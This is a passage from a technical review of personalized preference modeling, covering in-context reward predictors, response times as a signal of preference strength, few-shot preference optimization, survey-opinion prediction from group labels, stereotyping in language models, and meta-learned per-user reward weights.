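Logistic regression usually finds $\theta$ by gradient descent. It starts from an estimate of zero, and each step moves the estimate towards values that make the recorded choices more probable. The first step is proportional to $\hat{\mu}$, so the one-layer linear attention predictor amounts to logistic regression that stops after one step.

Further steps would correct the error. In the one-feature case with $\theta = 3$, the first step reaches the same estimate as before, which gives a prediction of 0.88. Repeating the update three times with the same step size gives 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, and further updates move the prediction towards the correct value of 0.95.

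Deeper transformers can carry out such steps. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), which Sun and colleagues cite, proves that transformers can perform logistic regression on their examples with close to the lowest possible error. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, constructed a softmax transformer in which every layer takes one step of a similar procedure. They also showed that training a single layer and applying it repeatedly produces such a model, and proved a limit on its error for data unlike the training data. Their labels contain no noise, so they recover only the direction of $\theta$, but that is enough to predict which response a person is more likely to choose.

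These proofs assume idealised data and do not guarantee that ordinary training on a few thousand users would produce such a transformer. They do show that the failure in the second theorem comes from the linear decoder, since more capable transformers can get a better answer from the same choices.

### Response time as a measure of strength

Sun and colleagues keep the linear decoder but add response times to the data. People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference, and the drift-diffusion model from psychology describes this mathematically. In this model, a person's evidence starts at zero and drifts at an average rate of $v = \phi\cdot\theta$, with random fluctuations. The person chooses the second response when the evidence reaches $+\tfrac12$ and the first when it reaches $-\tfrac12$, and the time this takes is the response time $t$. Without the times, the model's choice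 probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model.

The evidence ends at $\tfrac12 z$, so its average final value is $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[z]$. The random fluctuations average out to zero, so the average final value must also equal the drift rate multiplied by the average time, $v\,\mathbb{E}[t]$. Setting the two equal gives

$$\phi\cdot\theta = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

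Since $\mathbb{E}[z] = \tanh(v/2)$, the average time is $\tanh(v/2)/(2v)$. Between strengths 3 and 5, the share of choices for the preferred response rises only from 95% to 99%, but the average time falls by about a third, from 0.151 to 0.099 in the model's units. Times are therefore most useful when preferences are strong, because choices then give the least information about strength. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* reports the same pattern in simulations, where adding times helped considerably with strong preferences and made little difference with weak ones.

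The new predictor replaces each choice $z_l$ with $z_l/t_l$. If these ratios are accurate, the average over the examples approaches $2\Sigma\theta$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$. This limit is linear in $\theta$, so $U = \Sigma^{-1}$ works for everyone, including people unlike any in the training data.

The guarantee requires several people of the same type to answer every question. The program divides the average choice of $K$ annotators by their average time, and part of the error shrinks only as $K$ grows. For a single person who answers each question once, the average of $z/t$ overstates strength by 79% at $v = 1$, 56% at $v = 3$ and 39% at $v = 5$. The distortion is still milder than with choices alone. In the one-feature case, a decoder that is exact at $\theta = 1$ would predict 0.93 at $\theta = 3$, where the true value is 0.95. Without times, it would predict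 0.88.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) derives a weight that removes this bias from a single timed answer. With boundaries at $\pm b$, the weight for a quick answer is close to $b/t - 1/b$. Multiplying the choice by the weight gives an estimate of $v$ that is correct on average, whatever $v$ is. The method was developed for anonymous pools, where it recovers the average preference, which can't be recovered from choices alone. In a test on 98 people choosing between money now and more money later, the direction of the estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the participants' average preference, against about 0.994 for choices alone.

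Both methods assume that everyone has the same boundaries. Cautious people wait for more evidence, which makes them slower and more consistent. Suppose a person has boundaries at $\pm 1$ and a drift rate of 1. They choose their preferred response 88% of the time. But because they are slow, the formula for boundaries at $\pm\tfrac12$ gives a strength of 0.5 and predicts 62%. A prediction from choices alone would avoid this error, because how often a person chooses each response already reflects both their caution and the strength of their preference.

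### Results on simulated people

Sun and colleagues drew training types from two clusters of $\theta$ values and new types from a third. They simulated the choices and times with the drift-diffusion model and tested the linear layer and the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The table shows accuracy.

| Predictor | Examples contain | Familiar population | New population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Choices | 0.936 | 0.783 |
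| Linear attention | Choices and times | 0.878 | 0.891 |
| GPT-2 | Choices | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| GPT-2 | Choices and times | 0.905 | 0.875 |

Using response times raised accuracy on new types by 10.8 points for the linear layer and 18.1 points for GPT-2, but lowered it on familiar types by 5.8 and 2.0 points, respectively. Noise in the times may explain the drop, because one unusually quick answer produces a very large ratio that can dominate the average.

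Sun and colleagues conclude that the choices lack information because both architectures show the same pattern. But without times, GPT-2 did worse on new types than the linear layer, even though it is not limited to a linear decoder. Another possible explanation is that GPT-2 learned to recognise the two training clusters, which helps with familiar types but worsens its predictions for others.

Fitting an ordinary logistic regression to each new person's choices would help settle the question, because it uses no training population. If it scored near 0.89, the choices must have contained enough information. The paper does not report this comparison.

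The versions with and without times also have different training objectives, which may account for part of the gain. The version with times learns to predict the ratio $z/t$, while the other learns to predict a choice. The version with times also averages the choices of $K$ simulated annotators, and such averages reveal the strength of a preference even without times, much as the survey shares in GPO's data do. The paper does not report $K$ or the number of examples for these runs.

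### Food choices by 42 people

The test on real people used data from an earlier experiment in which 42 participants chose between pairs of gambles. Each gamble offered two foods, and the participant received one of them at random. Participants had already rated every food from −10 to 10, and each answered between 60 and 200 questions. Sun and colleagues grouped a few participants as a new type and trained GPT-2 on the rest.

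| Population | Examples contain | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Choices | 0.606 | 0.679 | 0.675 |
| Familiar | Choices and times | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| New | Choices | 0.581 | 0.625 | 0.631 |
| New | Choices and times | 0.605 | 0.667 | 0.705 |

Response times improved accuracy on the new type by 2.4 points with four examples and by 7.4 with sixteen. Accuracy on familiar people did not fall this time. These results are better evidence than the simulation, because real response times need not follow the drift-diffusion model.

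The test is still small and covers only a narrow kind of adaptation. The input features are each participant's own ratings of the foods, plus squares and products of those ratings. Since the inputs already include which foods a person likes, GPT-2 has to learn only how the person weighs a good outcome against a bad one. A simple rule, such as always choosing the gamble with the higher total rating, might also do well, but the paper compares only the two versions of GPT-2.

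### Timing people who read long responses

People comparing two chatbot responses spend most of their time reading, while choosing between gambles on food takes almost no reading. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) treats the recorded time as the sum of the decision time and a "non-decision time" for taking in the question. If the non-decision time is much longer than the decision time, the recorded time hardly varies with the strength of the preference. Dividing by it is then almost the same as dividing by a constant, and the curved relation returns. In the one-feature case, if reading takes ten times as long as an evenly balanced decision, a decoder that is exact at $\theta = 1$ predicts 0.88 at $\theta = 3$, the same as without response times.

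Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate reading time from the data and subtract it, provided it is constant. They suggest treating the greater difficulty of comparing long responses as an additional feature. Reading times that vary unpredictably between people remain an open problem, and annotators also take breaks and get distracted.

In the one large test on chatbot responses, response times did not help. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of choices by 227 crowdworkers. They compared times only between choices by the same annotator on texts of similar length, which should remove much of the variation in reading speed. The times still gave no useful indication of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this is because annotators also had to rate their certainty and justify their choices. A simpler interface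 might give better data.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, built an interface that separates reading from other activity. The text is blurred, and 300 participants revealed it by moving the mouse over it. Pairs of annotators who disagreed had read more slowly than pairs who agreed, at 338 against 315 milliseconds per word. That fits the idea that hard choices take longer, but the difference is only 7%. The participants also tended to skip the ends of responses, especially those they rejected, so a short reading time can mean that someone stopped early.

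Where people look and point may be more informative than the total time. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze while crowdworkers questioned chatbots. Adding these signals raised the accuracy of preference prediction from 55% to 64%. Mouse data was most useful for long responses, which people have to scroll through. However, to predict which of two responses a person preferred, the predictor used their behaviour on that same pair. Such recordings could supply context examples without people having to give ratings, but they aren't available for responses the person hasn't read yet.

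Developers can also measure how strong a preference is without using response times. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes collecting people's willingness to pay. Kaufmann and colleagues tried two other substitutes and measured their effect on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. Using annotators' statements that a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could be chance. Using agreement among the four annotators of each pair added 3.0 points. Measuring agreement requires several people to judge the same responses, so it suits a reward model for a population better than one for an individual.

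## Language models as predictors, from example answers or from a group's description

Most of the predictors described so far are small networks that take embeddings or ready-made features as input. A language model can instead predict preferences from text, either a new user's choices or a description of a group, such as "lives in the South". It has general knowledge that a small network lacks, but it also has preconceptions about groups.

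### Training a language model to read a user's choices

In *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization), Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, to write replies that suit a particular user. Each training input contains several of one user's past choices, written out in full, followed by a new prompt. The user has also chosen between two replies to the new prompt, and training teaches the model to favour the chosen one.

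The method scores replies as DPO does, from the ratio between the trained model's probability for a reply and the reference model's, except that the trained model also reads the user's past choices. Let $h$ be the logarithm of this ratio for the chosen reply minus the same logarithm for the rejected one. The penalty is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

This variant is known as IPO. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, it pushes the gap $h$ towards 5 and no further, whereas DPO always rewards a larger gap. After training, the model uses a few choices from a new user to write a suitable reply directly, without generating and ranking many candidates.

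In an extension, the model first writes a description of the user based on the choices, then uses it to write the reply. To train this step, the researchers showed the model pairs of descriptions and taught it to favour the one closer in meaning to the user's real description. This required descriptions of the training users, but a new user supplies only choices. Eight choices between two replies can distinguish at most $2^8 = 256$ kinds of user, and fewer if some of the choices give the same information.

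### Synthetic users

Collecting choices from thousands of people is slow and expensive, so Singh and colleagues used language models to generate more than a million choices. Their largest dataset has 1,500 invented users who differ in age, location, gender and many other personal details. Of the two smaller datasets, one contains film and book reviews for users who want them positive or negative and short or long. The other contains explanations for users with different levels of education.

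Language models tend to write similar replies to the same prompt, so the researchers asked a model for several viewpoints on each question and then for a reply from each viewpoint. For a question about learning to cook, one reply might recommend online videos and another a cooking class. When several models wrote the replies, the average similarity was 0.71, compared with 0.94 for a single model sampled in the ordinary way.

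A different problem was that short descriptions allowed inconsistent choices. If a description doesn't mention diet, the model playing the user might choose vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in another. When GPT-4o couldn't decide from the description, it chose at random and added a detail to it that would lead to the same choice in future. This step reduced the labels' unpredictability from about that of a 66–34 split to about that of a 97–3 split, which probably makes them more consistent than real people's answers.

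Singh and colleagues then tested the model on new users and new questions. A language model given each user's description compared every reply with one from the original Llama. The table shows how often the language model chose each method's reply over the original Llama's.

| Method | Information about the user | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with a few-shot prompt | Choices | 63.2% |
| Variational Preference Learning | Choices | 67.3% |
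| IPO | Apparently none | 72.4% |
| FSPO | Choices | 82.6% |
| FSPO with an inferred description | Choices | 90.3% |
| Llama with the real description | Description | 90.9% |

The paper doesn't describe the IPO row, but it appears to be a model trained on everyone's choices but not given examples from the individual user. If so, much of FSPO's advantage over the original Llama comes from general training on this dataset, and the rest comes from using the individual user's choices. The paper also lists a method labelled GPO at 62.8%, but this is a language model fine-tuned to imitate the chosen replies, not the small predictor that Zhao and colleagues designed.

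The original Llama, without extra training, did better when given a description of the user than the trained model did when given examples of the user's choices. But the users were synthetic, and their descriptions determined both their choices and the judge's verdicts. This favours descriptions more than a test on real people would, because nobody has such a complete description of a real person.

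### Results with real people

The researchers also recruited 50 people, divided evenly by gender and continent. Participants first chose between pairs of replies, and the FSPO model used these choices as context examples. They then compared its replies to 11 new questions with those of other models. They preferred FSPO's reply over the original Llama's 68.2% of the time, and over the reply of a model fine-tuned on the dataset's replies 72.3% of the time.

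This shows that a model trained only on invented users can write replies that real people prefer, but not that reading their choices was the reason. The study didn't compare it with a model trained on the same preferences without examples, and in the simulation the IPO model beat the original Llama 72.4% of the time, more often than FSPO did with real people. A simple test would have been to give the model another participant's choices. If people had liked those replies just as much, the improvement would not have depended on their own choices. The questions also resembled requests for recommendations and didn't cover contested values, on which people may differ more.

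### Chatbot training and the use of examples

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found that the training that turns a language model into a chatbot often makes it worse at learning from examples like these. This post-training teaches a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Across 76 comparisons on tasks such as predicting a person's opinions, it significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability, where each question has one right answer, it lowered accuracy in 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8.

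The researchers suggest that post-training may give models strong priors that a few examples can't easily overcome. A model that has learned to give the single best answer may also be poorly suited to questions where people disagree.

Spectrum Tuning, their alternative, starts from the base model and trains it on more than 40 data sources, including individuals' survey answers and numbers drawn at random. Each training sequence contains an optional description followed by many examples from the same source, such as one person's answers to a survey. The model predicts each answer from everything before it, so it has only the description for the first answer but also has 20 examples for the twenty-first. One sequence therefore trains the model on many different amounts of context.

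The program leaves out the description 20% of the time, so the model also learns to predict from examples alone. In those cases, the program doesn't penalize the model for getting the first answer wrong, because the model has nothing to base that prediction on. The program also shuffles the examples to teach the model to ignore their order. The model learns this only approximately, whereas GPO's architecture guarantees it.

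One test used individual respondents from the World Values Survey, which was not used in training. The table shows accuracy, with the average of $-\log p$ in brackets, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the person's real answer.

| Model | Base version | Chatbot version | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% (1.50) | 40.4% (4.10) | 42.6% (1.36) |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% (1.74) | 40.6% (4.35) | 44.3% (1.48) |
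| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% (1.57) | 39.4% (1.76) | 41.7% (1.42) |

The differences in accuracy are small, but the chatbot versions of Gemma and Qwen are far too confident. A penalty of 4.10 corresponds to giving the real answer a probability of about 1.7%, and a penalty of 1.36 to about 26%. Across all held-out multiple-choice tests, Spectrum Tuning reduced the penalty relative to the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons but raised accuracy significantly in only 3.

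These figures are averages over 1 to 21 examples, so they don't show how quickly the models learn about a person. With at most three examples of someone's preferences between chatbot replies, the results were less clear. Gemma scored lower after Spectrum Tuning than its chatbot version did (38.6% against 44.6%), but Qwen scored higher (51.4% against 46.3%).

### Predicting answers from a group's label

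Suh and colleagues trained four language models to predict a group's answers from its label alone, using SubPOP, a dataset of 3,229 Pew questions with the answers of 22 US groups. Each model's probabilities for the answer letters are its predicted distribution of the group's answers.

The training penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution to the predicted one, which is high when the model gives a common answer a low probability. The penalty is much larger for overconfident forecasts than for vague ones. If 60% of a group chose one answer and 40% chose another, a forecast of 90% and 10% has a penalty of 0.31, while a forecast of 50% and 50% has a penalty of only 0.02.

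Suh and colleagues tested the models on OpinionQA, whose questions were not in the training data. For Llama 2 7B, the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers fell from 0.173 with a prompt alone to 0.106 after training. A uniform guess scored 0.178, so the model was barely better than guessing before training. Even two samples of people from the same group differ by about 0.031, so the distance can't be expected to reach zero. On 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, training also reduced the error by about 40% compared with the best alternative.

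To compare groups, the researchers calculated how much of the avoidable error the training removed:

$$\text{improvement} = \frac{D_{\text{prompt}} - D_{\text{trained}}}{D_{\text{prompt}} - D_{\text{resampled}}}.$$

Here $D$ is the distance from the group's real answers, and $D_{\text{resampled}}$ is the distance between two samples of its members. For Americans aged 65 and over, this gives $(0.195 - 0.115)/(0.195 - 0.013) = 44\%$. Across the 22 training groups, the result ranged from 38% to 54% and averaged 47%, so about half of the avoidable error remained.

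People over 65 were not one of the training groups. The average improvement was 45% for four age groups absent from training and 43% for other absent groups. The questions were also new, but these groups overlap heavily with the training groups.

A model could improve in this way just by learning how Americans in general answer surveys. To test for this, Suh and colleagues gave the model one education label and compared its predictions with the real answers of people with a different level of education. In the real data, people with similar levels of education gave similar answers. The trained model reproduced this pattern across six levels, although only two had been in its training data. The untrained model did not, so training had taught the model to use the label.

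GPO's alignment scores on the 22 groups were between 0.92 and 0.95. Suh and colleagues' distances seem to use the same scale, in which case their models' alignment scores would be between 0.89 and 0.91. GPO's higher scores aren't good evidence that fifteen examples are better than a label, because GPO had probably trained on the test questions.

### New countries and new questions

In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, new questions were usually harder than new countries. The Llama results described earlier show this clearly, as do those of Vicuna, an older chatbot. The 13B version of Vicuna reached a similarity of 0.87 to 0.88 for new countries on familiar questions and 0.78 on new questions. Results for three versions of Qwen were mixed. The smallest scored 0.78 for African countries on familiar questions and 0.80 on new ones.

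The country's name also helped less with new questions. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3, replacing the name with that of a random other country lowered the score on new questions by only 0.02 to 0.03, about half as much as on familiar ones. The model had apparently learned some differences between countries on particular questions that did not fully carry over to other topics. Its predictions also varied less between countries than the real answers did, so such a model is likely to predict answers too close to the average for a country with unusual opinions.

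### Learning the differences between groups

In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) tried to improve predictions for small groups by teaching a model how opinions shift from one group to another. They divided respondents into narrow groups by combining characteristics such as age, gender and political orientation. A survey of thousands may include only a handful of people with a particular combination, so their answers are an unreliable guide to what such people think in general.

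Training begins with the method of Suh and colleagues, which fits the model to the recorded distribution of each group. The next stage compares pairs of groups that differ in one characteristic. Suppose that, across many pairs that differ only in where people live, the median answer on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5 in cities and 4 in villages. If the survey includes only a few older women from villages, the program takes the model's prediction for older women from cities, lowers its median by one, and trains the model to move its prediction for older women from villages towards the result. It makes the same comparison at every tenth percentile, so it can also capture differences in how widely opinions are spread.

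This works best if moving from a city to a village has the same effect on everyone. If the move changes older people's views but not younger people's, the average shift will be wrong for both groups. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that characteristics such as age and location are often related, but their method still worked well on real surveys.

Their main test differs from predicting an unseen group. For example, they drew a sample of 4,000 from a survey of about 39,000 people, trained the model on the sample's answers to one question, and predicted the distribution of answers for each narrow group in the full survey. They compared these predictions with the sample's own percentages. Across five surveys, the sample's percentages were an average distance of 0.135 from the full survey's. With Llama 3 8B, the distance was slightly larger after ordinary fine-tuning, at 0.139, and smaller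 with Distribution Shift Alignment, at 0.113.

The comparison therefore measures whether the model can remove random sampling error from small groups. The reported saving of 53% to 69% in survey data also refers to this task, in which people have already answered the question, so it does not mean that a language model can replace more than half of a survey on a new topic. Ordinary regression models can also share information between related groups, but none of the paper's comparisons uses one.

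In two examples from the European Social Survey, the predictions remained accurate for groups whose combination of characteristics did not appear in the training sample. The model had still trained on other people who shared each characteristic. It can predict the answers of older women living in villages without having trained on any, if it has learned from other groups how age, gender and place of residence affect answers.

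Predicting answers for a new country is harder. Huang and colleagues used the same split of countries and questions as Cao and colleagues and compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning. With Llama 3 8B, the additional stage reduced the error by 21% on new questions, 12% for new countries and 9% when both were new. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gain is smaller for new countries because differences between groups in one population may not hold in another. For example, young and old people may disagree about religion in one country but not in another.

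### Asking for percentages or simulating individuals

Suh and colleagues and Cao and colleagues took their predictions from the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters. A researcher can also ask a model to state the percentages, or have it play many members of the group one at a time and count the answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared these two methods on the base and post-trained versions of three open models. The study used 59 economics questions and described groups with terms such as "Republican" or "Protestant". The simulated people answered in their own words, and another language model matched each reply to one of four options.

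The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, so lower numbers are better. A uniform guess scored 0.582.

| Model | Stated percentages | Simulated individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.492 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.422 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.605 | 0.415 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.603 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.460 | 0.443 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.347 | 0.643 |
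| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | – |

Base models were better than post-trained models at simulating individuals, but usually worse at stating percentages. The most accurate predictions came from asking the larger post-trained models for percentages directly. Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model released in early 2026, had less than half the error of a uniform guess. Its developer does not release the base version, so outsiders cannot test whether it would simulate people better.

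The post-trained models did badly at simulation because their simulated people were too alike. Their replies shared 8 to 14 times as many word pairs as the base models' replies did. One explanation Grief-Albert and colleagues discuss is that a post-trained model always writes as a helpful assistant, so it produces an assistant's impression of a Republican instead of many different Republicans.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, reached a similar result on a larger set of questions with GPT-4o-mini. They used 84 questions on US politics and 20 combinations of race, gender and ideology, for a total of 1,680 cases. In 77% of these cases, asking the model once for the distribution of answers was more accurate than simulating twenty individuals.

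With only twenty simulated people, random error would make even a perfect simulation miss the real figure by about nine percentage points on average when opinion is evenly divided between two answers. But random error alone can't explain the result, because Gong and colleagues found that the simulated answers varied much less than real ones. The stated distributions varied only slightly more than the real answers.

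### Stereotypes and differences within groups

A model can exaggerate the differences between groups as well as make the members of each group too alike. Grief-Albert and colleagues checked for this exaggeration by comparing every pair of groups in their simulations. The post-trained models roughly doubled the differences, which fits the idea that they rely on stereotypes. The base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size but ranked them more accurately. At these averages, a real difference of 20 percentage points on a question would become about 40 points in a post-trained model and 14 in a base model.

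Training on survey data changes these tendencies. Before fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues' instruction-tuned Llama was much less accurate than the base version, with an average similarity of 0.61 against 0.77. Afterwards the two were almost equal, at 0.82 and 0.81, and both models' predictions varied too little between countries. Post-trained models' weaknesses in simulations therefore don't rule them out as a starting point for a specialised predictor.

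Models tend to spread their stated percentages too evenly, which can make them look more accurate than they are when a group's opinion is evenly divided. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) prompted Olmo 3.1 32B without naming a country, then ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely the model's stated answers matched those of each population. Mongolia came second, although the model had read almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia is evenly divided on many questions, so a uniform guess gets an alignment score of 0.863, close to the model's 0.888. For the United States, a uniform guess gets 0.800.

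Liu and colleagues also found that a model's stated percentages and its answer-letter probabilities often disagree. When they asked three open models to answer as a typical person from a given country, the two methods favoured different answers on 37% of questions. The stated percentages were closer to the real distributions (alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80), mainly because the letter probabilities put too much weight on one option. The two methods were about equally good at identifying the most popular answer.

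Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions so that the result reflects the answer the model would actually give. This makes sense for studying the model's behaviour, but the mixture was less accurate for predicting a group's opinions than the stated percentages alone, with 34% of the distribution in the wrong place instead of 29%.

### Comparing examples with descriptions

In the same experiments, Liu and colleagues directly compared the two kinds of information by giving six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two kinds of prompt. Both named the group. The first added five examples from a random group to show the answer format. The second added the named group's real answers to up to five other questions, chosen to be similar where possible.

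They report a score that combines accuracy with agreement between stated percentages and letter probabilities. Letter probabilities always match themselves, so their combined score equals their alignment score. The following results are combined scores averaged over the six models.

| Questions | Group's name only | Name and example answers |
|---|---|---|
| US groups on politics and society | 0.800 | 0.791 |
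| US groups on which books they would read | 0.661 | 0.727 |
| Countries on politics and values | 0.805 | 0.816 |

Example answers helped all six models predict interest in books and predict answers from different countries. On the social and political questions, they made the predictions of five models slightly worse. Adding examples caused a large drop in performance in the models that Zhao and colleagues prompted in 2023. Most of the six models here are much more capable, and newer models seem to have largely overcome that problem, though examples still don't always help.

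The pattern makes sense if a description works best when it is closely related to the question. The labels in the US tests were party, sex and race. Knowing that people are Democrats helps a lot in predicting their views on gun laws, but much less in predicting whether they would read a particular novel. The model was also probably trained on many polls about gun laws.

The gain on books may have another explanation. The examples show how often people say they would read a book at all, and that rate may be similar in every group. A model could use it without learning anything specific to Democrats or women. Giving the model another group's real percentages would separate the two explanations, much as a group-average baseline would for GPO. The comparison also covers only letter probabilities, which were less accurate than stated percentages in the tests on countries.

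In Suh and colleagues' comparison on OpinionQA, all four untrained models did worse with a label and five examples than with the best label-only prompt. But with examples, the models had to write out percentages in a fixed format, while the label-only prompts used the probabilities of the answer letters, so the change in format may explain the worse results.

A description of a group is often enough when it names the characteristic that divides people on the question and the model has learned about that division. Examples are more useful for individual tastes, for groups that little has been written about, and for opinions that have changed since the model was trained. Examples also make the input longer, because FSPO has to process several pairs of full replies each time it answers a user. Singh and colleagues kept many replies short so that the examples would fit.

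### When examples contradict the description

Suppose a user's profile says she is a rural conservative, but her first few choices all favour liberal answers. A good predictor should start with the profile and give it less weight as the choices accumulate. None of these studies tests this directly by giving a model examples that conflict with a description.

If there are two types of user and people choose in line with their type 75% of the time, each choice that goes against the description divides the odds that the description is right by three. The table shows how quickly the prediction should change, starting from two levels of confidence in the description.

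| Contradicting choices | Starting at 80% | Starting at 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 98% |
| 1 | 57% | 94% |
| 2 | 31% | 84% |
| 3 | 13% | 64% |
| 4 | 5% | 38% |

If 80% of people with this profile fit the description, the predictor should reverse its prediction after two contrary choices. A model that exaggerates the figure to 98% needs four. Stereotyping therefore does the most harm when there are few examples, which is the usual situation in this field.

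This danger seems real, because post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups in simulations and were often worse than base models at learning from examples. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that strong expectations are part of the reason, but they leave the explanation to future work. Spectrum Tuning might reduce the problem, because it trains a model on descriptions and examples together and rewards accurate probabilities, but its published results do not separate people who fit their description from people who don't.

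Such a test would be easy to build from existing surveys. A researcher could select respondents whose answers are unusual for their party, age or country, give a model each respondent's profile and a growing number of their answers, and record when its predictions begin to follow the answers rather than the profile. Repeating the test without the profile would show how much the profile had hindered its predictions.

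## Meta Reward Modeling: adapting by gradient steps instead of by context

GPO takes a new user's examples as input and does not update its weights. Meta Reward Modeling (Cai et al., January 2026) gives each user a small set of weights and updates them with a gradient step on that user's choices. On real feedback, it predicted new users' choices about one percentage point more accurately than GPO. In the same tests, GPO barely outperformed a shared reward model.

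### Two numbers per user

The method scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with a weighted sum:

$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x, y).$$

All users share the base reward functions $\phi_k$, and only the weights $w_u$ are specific to user $u$. The functions take embeddings from Skywork-Reward, an open reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Cai and colleagues set $K$ to 2, so each user is described by two weights. Doubling both weights makes the predictions more confident but doesn't change which response ranks higher. Accuracy therefore depends only on how a user weights one function relative to the other.

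### The inner loop: one step for one user

Let $d_j$ be the base scores of the chosen response in example $j$ minus those of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry penalty for the user's examples is $-\sum_j \log \sigma(w \cdot d_j)$. Starting from shared weights $w_0$, a gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ gives

$$w_u = w_0 + \alpha \sum_j \big(1 - \sigma(w_0 \cdot d_j)\big)\, d_j.$$

The factor in brackets is the probability that the starting weights gave to the rejected response, so a surprising choice moves the weights further than an expected one.

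Suppose one function rewards detail and the other plain language (the learned functions have no such names), and that $w_0 = (0.6, 0.4)$. A new user chooses a response that is one point lower on detail and one point higher on plain language, so $d = (-1, 1)$. Under the starting weights, this choice had probability $\sigma(-0.2) = 0.45$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the step adds $0.5 \times 0.55 \times (-1, 1)$ to the weights, which become $(0.325, 0.675)$.

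In the next comparison, response A leads by 1.5 points on detail and response B leads by one point on plain language. Before the gradient step, A's advantage is $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$, which gives A a 62% chance of being preferred. After the step on a single example, A's advantage is $0.49 - 0.68 = -0.19$ and its chance falls to 45%, so the prediction switches to B.

The published settings are more conservative. Cai and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, whose first step moves each weight by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. On PRISM that rate is 0.001. If Adam starts afresh for each user, as it does in their released example code, one step can only move each of the two weights up or down by 0.001. That leaves four possible sets of weights for the entire population. The example code takes five steps, which allows a few more. The effect of such small changes depends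 on the size of the starting weights and the base scores.

A gradient step also has something in common with in-context learning. If $w_0$ were zero, the step would extract the same information from the examples as the one-layer attention predictor in *In-Context Reward Adaptation*.

### The outer loop: learning where to start

The starting weights come from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a procedure from 2017. The program splits each training user's choices into a support set $s$ and a query set $q$. It takes the inner step on the support set, then measures the penalty on the query set with the adapted weights:

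$$w_0 \leftarrow w_0 - \beta\, \nabla_{w_0} \sum_u L^{q}_u(w_u).$$

The base functions receive the same kind of update. Suppose the user in the example above chose B. The penalty for that comparison is 0.97 with the starting weights and 0.60 after the step. The outer loop minimizes the penalty after the step, rather than the penalty before it as ordinary training would. It can therefore settle on starting weights that predict rather badly by themselves, provided that one step from them usually produces weights that predict well.

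Because $w_u$ depends on $w_0$, the program must differentiate through the inner step. For plain gradient descent, this multiplies the query gradient by $I - \alpha H$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the support penalty. With two weights per person, the extra computation is small.

Cai and colleagues put 10% of each user's training data in the support set and 90% in the query set. On PRISM, where people made few comparisons, 10% is about one comparison. For new users, the model adapts on all the comparisons set aside for them, so it has less data to adapt on during training than it does later.

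### Extra weight for users who are hard to predict

Averaging the penalty over all users favours the majority, as it does in a shared reward model. To counter this, the outer loop multiplies each user's query penalty $L_u$ by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_u - \tau}{\gamma}\right).$$

The threshold $\tau$ separates the hardest users in each batch from the rest, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. In the main experiments, the threshold is the median penalty, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and a batch contains two users. If their penalties are 0.9 and 0.5, the threshold is 0.7, and the harder user gets a weight of 0.60 and the other 0.40.

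A high penalty can come from unusual tastes, which a model could learn, or from careless choices, which it couldn't, and the formula treats both alike. When Cai and colleagues set the threshold to select only the hardest tenth of each batch, accuracy fell even for the worst-served users.

### LoRe: the same sum without a learned start

The weighted sum comes from LoRe (Bose et al., April 2025), which adapts an idea from recommender systems. Users' scores for items can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. If a few underlying tastes explain most of the table, each row is roughly a weighted sum of a few basic rows. There are too many possible chatbot responses to give each one a column, so LoRe computes the basic scores from a response's embedding $e(x,y)$ as $A\,e(x,y)$, where the matrix $A$ has one row per basic taste.

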